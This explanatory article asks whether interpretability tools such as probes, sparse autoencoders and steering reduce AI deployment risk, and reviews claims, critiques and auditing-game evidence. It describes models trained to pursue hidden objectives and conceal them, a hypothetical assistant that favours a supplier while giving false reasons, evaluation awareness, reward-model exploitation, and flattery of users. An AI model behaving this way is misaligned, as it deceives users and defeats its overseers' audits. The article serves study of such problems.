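# Do AI interpretability tools reduce deployment risk? The claims, the evidence and the tests

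## What are interpretability tools, and what is deployment risk?

Interpretability tools are methods that read or alter the internal state of an AI model to explain, predict or change what the model does. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these tools to look for hidden flaws before release, monitor models in use and correct faults. Deployment risk is the expected harm from a model once people use it, based on how likely and how severe each harm is. Developers and vendors say the tools lower this risk. Much research in the field assumes the same, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the assumption largely untested in their survey of that research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

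### Inside a model

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result back to them. The list after layer 40 is therefore the token's original numbers plus everything the first 40 layers added. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token.

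These running numbers are called activations, and they exist only while the model processes a particular text. The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes. Training sets them, and they stay the same across conversations until somebody retrains the model.

Anyone with the model's files can print all of these numbers, but interpreting them is hard. A single position in the list (a "neuron") rarely stands for a single idea. In a toy example from Scott Alexander's glossary of interpretability methods (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Most tools therefore look mainly for directions, which are particular combinations of activations.

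White-box methods use a model's internals, and black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. The distinction comes from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applies it to the access that an outside auditor gets. An auditor with black-box access can write prompts and read replies. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, the gradients (explained below) and the ability to retrain the model. Grey-box access is anything in between. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, which an auditor can lack even with all the weights. Some white-box methods are not interpretability tools. For instance, an auditor can retrain a model to see whether a dormant ability surfaces and learn nothing about how the model works.

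### What goes in and what comes out

Suppose a company uses a language model as a purchasing assistant that reads bids for office equipment and recommends one. During training, it developed a preference for one supplier, a fictional firm called Ostrel. When a buyer asks why it chose Ostrel, it cites delivery times or build quality. Researchers deliberately build similar models, called "model organisms", with a known flaw for auditors to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models covering 14 hidden behaviours, including self-promotion and secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained them not to disclose these behaviours when asked.

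A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations and outputs a score for one property. To build one, a researcher runs the assistant on labelled examples, say 500 recommendations that followed the bids and 500 that favoured Ostrel against them, saves the activations at one layer, and fits a formula that separates the two groups. The formula is usually linear: score = w · h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned numbers of the same length, and b is a constant. Building a probe for Ostrel requires somebody who already suspects that the assistant favours Ostrel. Without that suspicion, the researcher has to probe for something more general, such as giving a false reason. Barez and colleagues also stress that a high score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

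A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that learns to rewrite the activations h as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. This gives h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the features and z holds their strengths. Training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance. The result is a short list of active features for each token. The features have no names, so a language model usually reads the passages where each feature is most active and writes a label for it. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their models on 50 general prompts, kept the 50 strongest features at each token, and had another model remove those that looked like noise. For the purchasing assistant, an auditor might see features for prices and desks, along with one labelled "product endorsement".

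Steering changes a model's activations without changing its weights. The researcher averages the activations on each of two contrasting sets of text and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction v. Adding a multiple of v while the model answers a prompt turns the activation h into h + αv and alters the reply. In AuditBench, one such direction came from the contrast between an honest and a deceptive reply, and the auditor saw the normal and steered answers side by side. Somebody auditing the purchasing assistant would ask why it chose Ostrel and compare the two answers. Steering can also check the other tools' findings. If a probe has found an "Ostrel direction", subtracting it should change the assistant's recommendations.

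Activation verbalisers describe a model's activations in words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) defines an activation oracle as a model that takes activations and a question and returns a written answer. The oracle is a lightly retrained copy of the model under study, and the researcher inserts the activations at placeholder positions in its prompt, where words would normally go. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples from an ordinary model, then applied them to altered versions of that model without further training. An auditor could give an oracle activations recorded before the assistant began writing and ask, "Which supplier does the assistant intend to recommend, and why?"

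The other main design does not require a question. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a pair of networks, both copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original, on the reasoning that the text must then have captured much of what was in the activation. In both designs, the output is text from a language model, and it can be wrong.

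Gradient attribution scores how strongly each token in a prompt affects one chosen output, such as the probability of the word "Ostrel". It does this by computing a gradient for each token, which is the rate at which one number changes when another changes slightly. If the supplier's name scores high and the prices score near zero, the auditor has reason to be suspicious. The scores don't show how the model gets from the name to the recommendation. Researchers can also apply the calculation to the model's internal features, at which point the method overlaps with circuit tracing.

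Circuit tracing tries to find the route from a prompt to an output. It produces a graph in which the nodes are features or parts of the network and the arrows show what influences what. For the purchasing assistant, the graph might show a path from the supplier's name, through a "trusted brand" feature, to the recommendation, with the price features having little influence. The researcher then switches off nodes on the path to see whether the recommendation changes, because a graph without such a test is only a hypothesis. Most current methods explain the production of one token at a time, Barez and colleagues note, so a three-paragraph justification is much harder to explain than a single name.

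### Three uses

Developers use these tools in three ways, and a tool that suits one may be useless for another. One use, the alignment audit, is a search for hidden or unintended goals and behaviours in a model, usually before release. The auditor has only one model to examine and perhaps a few weeks to do it, so a tool can be slow and noisy but still be useful if it suggests something worth checking, such as the possibility that the assistant favours a particular supplier.

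Monitoring happens while customers use the model. A monitor has to process a very large number of conversations, mostly harmless ones, and its output has to trigger a block, a warning or a human review. It therefore needs to use little compute and have a low false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases flagged by mistake. A linear probe needs one multiplication per activation, while a natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. Anthropic calls the autoencoder impractical to run on every token of a long transcript.

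The third use is repairing or shaping the model. To repair it, a developer might steer the assistant away from Ostrel in every conversation, or edit the weights. Barez and colleagues distinguish concept erasure, which tries to remove everything the model represents about a topic, from knowledge editing, which replaces one stored association with another. A developer can also use a tool indirectly, to find the training documents behind the preference and remove them before training again. Shaping means using a tool during training, for example by penalising the model whenever a probe detects the unwanted property.

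### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers settled most of the vocabulary of risk long before language models existed. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft product standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. That definition doesn't fit financial harm well, such as an inflated bill for desks. The risk lexicon (2021) from the British government's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) also includes economic loss and damage to businesses. This broader definition suits AI models better, since much of what can go wrong with them involves money, privacy or deception and leaves nobody physically hurt.

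The assistant's preference for Ostrel is a flaw in a model, and in these terms a hazard. It becomes harm when a company pays too much. A flawed model causes no harm if nobody uses it, and a model without flaws can still contribute to serious harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The Ostrel preference is a malfunction. Using a well-behaved model to polish a scam letter is malicious use. Systemic risks, such as labour market disruption, may come from millions of conversations in which nothing goes wrong.

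ISO/IEC defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Much of this lies outside the model, as an example with made-up numbers for the purchasing assistant shows. Suppose the company makes 1,000 purchases a month and Ostrel bids on 200 of them (exposure). The assistant recommends Ostrel over a better bid in one in ten of those cases, which gives 20 bad recommendations (events). A purchasing officer rejects half of them (avoidance). The other ten orders go through, each costing £2,000 more than it should, so the expected loss is £20,000 a month.

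The loss can change even if every weight in the model stays the same. If the company lets the assistant place orders without approval, the loss doubles to £40,000. If the officer's screen shows the lowest bid beside each recommendation, and the officer now catches nine in ten, it falls to £4,000. A company that does no business with Ostrel loses nothing. If the purchases are valves for hospital ventilators, the severity is far greater. Deployment risk depends on the users, the model's permissions and the other safeguards, so it can't be calculated by inspecting the model alone. It also includes users' mistakes and abuses, because ISO/IEC count reasonably foreseeable misuse along with intended use.

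Residual risk is the risk that remains once all the safeguards are in place, which is £20,000 a month in the first version of the story. The value of another safeguard is the amount by which it reduces this risk. An activation monitor would save the company nothing if it flagged only the ten recommendations the officer already rejects, even though the monitor worked.

The same guide ranks design changes first among the ways to reduce risk, then guards and protective devices, then information for users, because guards can fail and users may ignore instructions. Repairing a model is a design change, and a monitor is a guard. An audit is part of risk analysis, which identifies hazards and estimates risk, and it reduces risk only if somebody acts on its findings.

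### The rival methods

A developer without interpretability tools still has other ways to find or contain a model's hidden preference. A tool therefore has to be judged by its uplift, meaning how much better an auditor or monitor does with it than without it, at equal effort. How informative this comparison is depends on how strong the alternative methods are.

Behavioural testing, in which a tester gives the model prompts and studies the replies, is the main one. A tester could submit the same bids to the purchasing assistant twice, with the suppliers' names swapped, and see whether it still recommends the same supplier name. Testers can also go well beyond ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditor tools that force the opening words of a reply, make the model write the user's side of the conversation, or have a helper model generate up to 100 test scenarios at a time. None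 of these tools reads or changes the model's activations.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the case that such tests show how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues object that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so testers mostly find what they thought to look for. The name-swap test, for example, is easy only for someone who has already thought to check how the assistant treats suppliers. Another problem is evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and an assistant that did so could treat every bidder fairly only while it was being tested.

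Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a person or a second model can read them. If the assistant's notes contain the line "choose Ostrel, then find a reason", a reader can see without a probe that the choice came before the reason. Reading the steps works only to the extent that they reflect what drives the answer.

Text classifiers filter a model's inputs and outputs. They range from simple pattern matching to a language model that judges each message. They are the obvious alternative to activation probes for monitoring, since both score live traffic. They would struggle to detect the Ostrel preference, because each recommendation reads like ordinary advice on its own.

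Log review examines accumulated records. An accountant with no knowledge of AI who compared a year of orders with the bids received would see that Ostrel was winning too often, but only after the company had paid.

A developer can also try to fix the model without interpretability tools. They can retrain it on examples of fair recommendations, or use the system prompt, the standing text that precedes every conversation, to tell it to ignore brand names, which takes almost no effort to try.

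## What is claimed for the tools, and what must be true for a finding to reduce harm?

Suppose an auditor examines the purchasing assistant with a sparse autoencoder and notices that a feature labelled "product endorsement" is active whenever Ostrel bids. This finding saves no money until the auditor sees why the feature matters, the developer acts on it, and the fix works. If a tester had already exposed the preference by swapping the suppliers' names, the autoencoder made no difference. Public claims about interpretability tools usually concern only some of these steps.

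### From a finding to a smaller loss

A tool reduces harm only if every condition in this table holds. The symbols belong to the formula further down.

| Condition | Symbol | How it could fail for the purchasing assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hazard exists | p, s | The assistant treats all suppliers fairly |
| The tool surfaces it | d | The autoencoder has no feature for the preference |
| The reader recognises it | d | The auditor takes "product endorsement" for a normal part of giving advice |
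| No other method would have caught it in time | d with tool − d without | A tester has already swapped the suppliers' names |
| Someone acts | a | The developer finds the evidence thin and releases the model on schedule |
| The action works | e | Retraining removes the preference for desks but not for printers |
| Nothing done with the tool adds offsetting harm | K | Steering the assistant away from Ostrel also makes it overlook late deliveries |

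Recognition can fail even when the tool works correctly. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, imagines a feature that seems to respond to guns. We can't tell from the feature alone whether the model is dangerous or just able to identify a dangerous object.

A finding must also come in time. The accountant's review of past orders fails this condition, and interpretability findings can fail it too. When Anthropic set its safety goals in February 2026, it warned that applying these techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before the model's first release.

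A check that works can still add nothing if other checks already catch the same problems. Anthropic's safety roadmap (2026) gives an example, though the check did not involve model internals. The company reviewed a representative sample of the data and rewards from the later stages of training for conflicts with the published principles that its Claude models are meant to follow. The review found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later re-run flagged nothing.

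In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by the later conditions. Their standard is "actionability", the extent to which an insight enables concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. This is a stricter standard than most papers use, but meeting it doesn't guarantee reduced harm, since a developer can act on a finding and fail, or act on something an easier test had already found.

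### The formula

The conditions combine into one expression for the expected loss that a tool prevents:

ΔR = Σ pᵢ · sᵢ · (dᵢ with tool − dᵢ without) · aᵢ · eᵢ − K

The sum runs over the hazards a model might have, numbered i. For each hazard, p is the chance that the model has it, and s is the expected loss if nobody corrects it, taking into account how many people use the model and for what. The chance that somebody detects the hazard in time is d, the chance that a detection leads to action is a, and the share of the loss that the action removes is e. K is the expected harm that using the tool adds. Because p, s, d, a and e are multiplied together, the tool has no benefit for a hazard if any of them is zero.

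The difference between the two values of d is the tool's uplift, which assumes equal effort on both sides.

Multiplying averages in this way is valid only if the terms are independent within each hazard, meaning that the extra flaws the tool finds are as harmful, as likely to prompt action and as easy to fix as the rest. Real audits could break this assumption in either direction. For example, a tool might mostly find mild flaws, or developers might distrust evidence from inside the model and act on it less often. Adding up the hazards also requires that fixing one doesn't worsen another and that no harm is counted twice.

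The formula leaves out one possible benefit. Even if a tool detects nothing new, it may explain the cause of a flaw found by other means and so lead to a better fix. Counting this benefit requires comparing the whole product d · a · e with and without the tool, not just the detection rates.

### A worked case

Take an invented flaw with p = 0.02 and s = 100, in any unit of loss. With no safeguards the expected loss is 2. Existing methods detect the flaw half the time, the developer acts on 60% of detections, and a typical fix removes half the loss. The expected loss is then

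2 × (1 − 0.50 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 1.70.

With the tool, detection rises from 0.50 to 0.55, and the expected loss becomes

2 × (1 − 0.55 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 1.67.

The tool has prevented a loss of 0.03, before subtracting K, which is about 2% of the loss that remained without it. Its owner could truthfully say that audits with the tool find 55% of such flaws, and a customer who heard only that figure might well think the tool had cut the risk in half.

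Perfect detection would reduce the total loss only to 1.40, because the developer would still ignore four in ten detections and fixes would still remove only half the loss. If the developer bought no tool but acted on 90% of detections, the total loss would be 1.55, an improvement five times as large as the tool's. A tool that left detection at 0.50 but helped engineers find the cause, so that fixes removed 70% of the loss, would reduce the total loss to 1.58.

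The benefit can also easily shrink or disappear. If each additional flaw causes a loss of 20 instead of 100, the tool prevents a loss of 0.006. If the loss per flaw stays at 100 but using the tool creates a 3-in-10,000 chance of causing the full loss of 100 some other way, K is 0.03, which cancels the benefit.

Developers rarely know p or s precisely, so the formula won't produce a reliable total for a real model. It is more useful for identifying which term a claim is about.

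### What developers and vendors promise

Much of the recent argument responds to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The essay gives a company goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Separately, Amodei gives a personal forecast. He would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years interpretability will be what he calls an "MRI for AI", a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI.

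The 2027 goal concerns detection with the tool and sets no comparison with other methods, so the invented audit above, at 55%, would satisfy the word "most". Amodei does argue that the comparison should favour interpretability, at least for deception. He writes that testing a model for deceit by talking to it is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists, which is not useless but is plainly unreliable. If he is right, detection of deception without the tool is low, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

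Beyond detection, Amodei expects developers to alternate between interpretability and training, much as a doctor might scan a patient, prescribe a drug and scan again to see whether it is working. He suggests that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model past its safeguards. But he acknowledges that much of this was still missing in 2025. He imagines researchers knowing every concept and circuit in a model and asks "So what?", pointing to a gap between the theory and its practical value.

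His evidence that the gap was closing was an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. More than one team succeeded, and some of those teams used interpretability tools productively. This shows that the tools can contribute to a successful audit, but the size of their benefit depends on whether the same teams would have succeeded without them.

Anthropic later adopted a goal that compares interpretability with behavioral methods. According to *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of Anthropic's safety commitments, the company committed in February 2026 to using interpretability in its pre-release assessments in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". The target date was 1 October 2026. Anthropic had moderate confidence in meeting this part of the goal and high confidence in meeting the others.

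On 19 October Anthropic retired the goal in its current form, to spend more time working out which goals are most effective for alignment. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that evidence from it appeared in all recent system cards, the documents that describe a model's pre-release tests. This describes how much Anthropic uses the tools, but the update includes no measure of what they added to behavioural testing, which was the point of the goal's original wording.

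Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, makes a more immediate promise. Its product page, *Large Language Models*, offers to "predict failures before deployment" and to find problems that benchmarks and standard evaluations miss. Taken literally, this promise covers the first four conditions in the table, including the comparison with other methods.

The research results that accompany Goodfire's offer mostly don't show that its tool catches problems that standard evaluations miss. In one project, Goodfire used probes as a training signal for Google's Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model, and reports 58% fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). The researchers knew beforehand which fault they wanted to reduce, so the result concerns fixing a known fault. A second project comes closer, because Goodfire used probes to find unwanted behaviours that emerged in the later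 stages of training and to trace one of them to particular training examples. Removing those examples and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%. To show that the tool catches what standard evaluations miss, Goodfire would also need to run those evaluations on the same model and count what they found.

Other Goodfire offers are about quality more than harm. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises a "health check" that identifies undertraining, information bottlenecks and similar defects before they affect performance. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* offers to diagnose failures before they occur in production. A customer may find this well worth paying for, but an undertrained model isn't necessarily harmful.

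The same real failure can be used to support opposite conclusions about the need for interpretability tools. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users extravagantly, encourage impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* presents this as a failure of black-box evaluation, because OpenAI had tested the update before release but the problem became apparent only when users reported it. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that people noticed the flattery from the model's behaviour, worked out the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it with better training and a new system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody found a circuit or set of activations responsible for the problem.

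Both descriptions can be true. Existing methods caught the flattery, but too late for the people who had already used the update. An interpretability tool could have helped, though nobody has shown that one would have. Potts, a Stanford researcher who defends the field, says that it would have been convincing if interpretability had played an important role in this episode, and that without this there is still no safety success story.

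### What advocates tell governments

Policy advocates tend to make broader but more hedged claims. The central claim of *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a June 2025 Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow, is that interpretability "could" serve as a front-line defence against weaknesses in today's most advanced systems. The three intended uses are correcting outdated facts inside a model, making a model forget secrets or hazardous knowledge, and blocking jailbreaks.

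All three depend on further research. The author acknowledges that editing facts and removing knowledge currently damage a model's other abilities, and hopes that interpretability will reduce these side effects. The argument about jailbreaks relies on Amodei's essay and on a possible breakthrough. So the memo supports funding the research, which is mainly what the author wants from the government, but a buyer can learn little from it about the safety of a system on sale now. The author adds that a strong safety strategy also needs evaluations and control measures.

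One of the memo's recommendations applies to current purchases. It urges federal agencies to prefer interpretable AI when they buy systems for high-stakes work, and to count a lack of understanding against a system. Agencies would need to rank systems by interpretability, and the author concedes that such a ranking is difficult to define. Even with a good ranking, an agency could buy the more interpretable system, never examine it, and get no reduction in risk.

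The memo's larger aim is to give agencies the confidence to deploy AI more widely in high-stakes settings. That may be a good aim, but wider use adds to the expected loss. In the worked case, the tool reduced the expected loss from 1.70 to 1.67. If the reassurance leads customers to use the model for 2% more work of the same kind, the loss is back at 1.70. The additional work presumably brings benefits, which may outweigh the added loss, but those benefits are not a reduction in risk.

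Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* that dominance in AI will come from achieving interpretability, as mastery of biotechnology came from understanding how living things work. This claim is about national competitiveness, and it could be true without any change in the harm that a given model does.

### Useful without being reliable

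Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model. He once accepted the argument that only interpretability could make safeguards against a deceptive AI highly reliable. The reasoning is that a sufficiently capable model can give testers the answers they want, but faking its internal processing seems much harder.

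Nanda (2025) rejects this argument in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, which he wrote in a personal capacity. He thinks people who make it hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Models pack many more concepts into their activations than they have neurons, and the best tools for separating them leave errors. It is also very hard to prove a negative, because an auditor who finds no deceptive circuit may have missed one. Nanda asks whether one would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to be sure. He suggests roughly defining high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. He doesn't expect any current line of research, whether or not it looks inside the model, to provide that for systems far more intelligent than people. He is less sure about what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

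One commenter on the essay proposed a way around the problem of proving a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything that might be hidden in the rest. Another commenter replied that no existing explanation accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model that it covered. The proposal may be sound in principle, but it was far from practical.

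Nanda hopes for a tool that fails in different cases from the other safeguards, which he calls a de-correlated signal. A tool of the same accuracy adds less when it finds flaws that the other safeguards already find. Suppose behavioural tests find half of all flaws and an interpretability tool, used alone, finds one in ten. If the two are independent, the tool also finds one in ten of the flaws that the tests miss, and detection rises to 55%. If the tool finds only flaws that the tests also find, detection stays at 50%. If it finds only flaws that they miss, detection reaches 60%.

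A developer may then need to convince other people that a model is deceptive. Another commenter, who works on methods for using untrustworthy models safely, doubted that evidence from inside the model would convince them. If that doubt is right, the value of a in the formula would be lower for the flaws that only the tool had found.

Nanda's team changed its research in line with his doubts. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk given that December, described a move away from complete reverse-engineering and towards "proxy tasks", which have an objective measure of success and stand in for safety goals that researchers can't yet test directly. One example would be counting how often auditors find the flaw in a model organism with and without a particular tool. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself a convert to probes, which he described as simple,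 boring and effective. Robert Wiblin, introducing the interview, said Nanda thinks the older ambition of complete reverse-engineering is probably dead.

This claim is smaller than Amodei's and easier to test. Its weakness is that it relies on a proxy, and a planted preference may be easier to find than one that developed by accident. If so, the measured detection rate will be too high for real models.

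### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao still defends the older goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI and wrote the essay as a personal opinion a few days after Nanda's talk.

Gao argues mainly by analogy with fixing software. A programmer can look for a bug by making the program print messages at various points, but each message gives only a little information, and the combined picture may be misleading. A debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the program's internal state directly, often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would do the same for questions that behaviour can't settle, such as whether a model is scheming or only appears to be.

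A second argument is that if researchers know why a safety method works, it is more likely to keep working, or they are at least more likely to have some warning before it fails. Someone who repairs a program by changing settings until it works doesn't know when it will break again. Safety methods that work for unknown reasons have the same problem, and future AI may differ a lot from current models. In terms of the formula, the ambitious programme would improve both detection and e, and would keep e from falling as models change.

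Gao also argues that the field can tell whether it is making progress. One test replaces everything outside a proposed circuit with average values and checks whether the model still performs the behaviour. In 2022 researchers explained how a small model works out which of two named people a sentence should mention next. Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between tokens) with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, using a slightly stricter version of the test.

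Gao points out that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the newer circuits come from models trained from scratch to be easy to interpret. On the strictest measures the field can devise, every existing technique still scores zero. An interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, is still only a goal. The programme has little to offer anyone deciding whether to release a frontier model this year. Gao presents it as a bet that could bring large benefits and says that full understanding might not be possible.

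A commenter on the essay questions what "full understanding" could mean. AI models absorb more detail about the world than one person can hold in mind. Requiring only that a person be able to answer any single question about the model, given enough time, doesn't solve the problem, because to be certain of the answer, that person must rule out hidden structure anywhere else in the network that would overturn it. When a researcher switches off one component, others may also compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the first one did. If the goal is instead to find answers that are more robust but not certain, the commenter sees little difference from the pragmatic approach. The commenter still wants people to pursue most of this research, because it may produce new kinds of tools and is more likely to apply to future systems.

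Another commenter offered Gao some support. When developers use a pragmatic method to find a signal, such as a probe's score, and then select or train models against it, they reward models that hide whatever the probe detects. The method therefore becomes less useful the more developers rely on it. Deeper understanding might let them correct the problem at its source, and might be harder for a model to evade. This seems the better reason to keep some people working on ambitious interpretability, though it remains a conjecture because nobody yet has the understanding needed to test it.

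### The sceptics

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott think the ambitious version of interpretability is a mistake, not merely unlikely to succeed. They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that scientists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule. A modern model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can use has to fit into perhaps a paragraph, under a kilobyte. If so short a description captured the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. Any usable explanation must therefore leave out the long tail of unusual cases, where a lot of the danger lies.

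They also list several disappointing results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most to a model's decision, barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. In 2021 researchers found a pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron of a language model, but it disappeared when they used a different dataset. Google DeepMind spent months analysing how a 70-billion-parameter model performed one task, and the components it identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. DeepMind later cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

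Potts answers the general argument by comparing AI with biology. Neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up. The comparison is a fair reply to the claim that the project is hopeless, but it doesn't address compression.

A better answer to the compression objection is that an auditor often doesn't need a complete explanation. An auditor can expose the Ostrel preference by finding one path from the supplier's name to the recommendation, even if the explanation omits much else. The objection is much stronger against an auditor who wants to conclude that a model has no hidden preferences, because the explanation could have omitted one.

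Some sceptics argue that a model could in principle hide deceptive behaviour so well that no feasible inspection of its weights would reveal it. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts this possibility but distinguishes it from what training actually produces. Networks that learn from data are a special class of systems, and there is little reason to expect them to hide things as thoroughly as cryptography could.

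Hendrycks and Hiscott are also less hostile to interpretability than their title suggests. They favour representation engineering, which identifies patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. This includes much of what others call probing and steering. They object to explanations built up from small parts, but their view of which tools to use now is fairly close to Nanda's.

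Segerie argues that whatever you want to do with interpretability, you can probably do better with other methods. This objection applies to all the tools. If DeepMind announced that it had discovered deception in a language model, Segerie would expect the discovery to have come from ordinary prompting. There might also be nothing inside the model to find. Just as a factory cleaning robot may not have a plan for the jungle, a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may not be planning to, but the model could still act badly once the opportunity came.

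Segerie also worries about K. Interpretability can give people a false sense of control, and its insights can make models more capable. Segerie's example of the latter is the discovery of induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in a text, which helped engineers design better architectures. Potts cites the same discovery as one of the field's successes. Whether it is a benefit or a harm depends on whether one thinks more capable models are safer, which interpretability research can't settle.

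Interpretability research also takes time that people could spend on other safety work. Segerie reports that 14 of the 16 final projects on one advanced AI safety course in 2023 were about interpretability. If other work reduces more risk per hour, some of those students would have reduced more risk by doing that instead, even if every interpretability project succeeded.

Richard Ngo gave the best-known reply in the comments on Segerie's essay. He thought Segerie's approach was the wrong way to reason about new science, because major breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. This is a good argument for funding research, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular tool makes a particular release safer, since one could say the same of a tool that did nothing.

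A more specific reply is that the alternatives may get worse. Segerie expected dangerous models to reason in readable English, so their written steps would be easier to monitor than their activations. A commenter on Nanda's essay thought it fairly likely that the models most in need of control would reason in ways that people can't observe. Suppose that behavioural methods come to detect 20% of flaws instead of 50%, and an independent tool still catches 10%. The tool's benefit in the worked case rises from 0.03 to 0.048 because the other methods miss more, but the total expected loss, even with the tool, rises from 1.67 to 1.83.

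If a livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, Potts would rely in the near term on large, varied teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave. Potts would also use the same budget to make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, for when those tests begin to fail.

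## Do the tools help auditors find problems that other methods miss?

To measure how often auditors succeed, researchers need to know what flaws a model has. Nobody knows that for an ordinary model, so researchers run auditing games, in which one group trains a flaw into a model and auditors who don't know what the flaw is look for it. An interpretability tool's uplift for that flaw is how much more often auditors with the tool find it than equally skilled auditors without the tool.

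### Four teams and one model

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues describe a game they ran, which later studies have reused. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that imitates human judgement to score replies. Reward models make mistakes, and the researchers invented 52 examples, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 through made-up documents, then trained it to exploit 47. It also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Further training stopped it from revealing this aim.

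Four teams then investigated the model, with varying access to its internals and its training data. After an open-ended search, each team received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded by finding the small part of the training data that described the 52 mistakes, after which they could read the list or ask the model for it. The only team without access to the training data failed.

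The best team used a sparse autoencoder and needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until finding one that responded to passages about reward model mistakes. The researchers later found the documents just as well by typing the same sentence into a semantic search of the training data, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning. The search worked because the sentence and the documents were both about AI systems misbehaving. Finding the documents therefore didn't require looking inside the model, although the first method had initially seemed to extract knowledge that the model was hiding.

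The autoencoder did better when the only clue was that the model had put chocolate in an omelette. Searching the training data for that recipe returns more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward model mistakes, and by switching these features on and off, the researchers showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. The autoencoder supplied evidence that the data search had missed, though in a follow-up study by people who already knew the answer.

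Anthropic concluded that the work did not yet show whether interpretability helps in real audits. Four teams are too few to compare, especially because they differed in skill and access. Success in this game also depended largely on finding a set of documents that explained the flaw, and a real flaw may not have such documents.

### Agents as auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but a language model can start afresh each time. Later in 2025, Anthropic built an investigator agent, a language model that plans and carries out its own audit, and ran it on the same flawed model. The agent had tools for chat, data analysis and interpretability, and it won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. The agents tended to fixate on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many of them in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to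 42% without any new tools.

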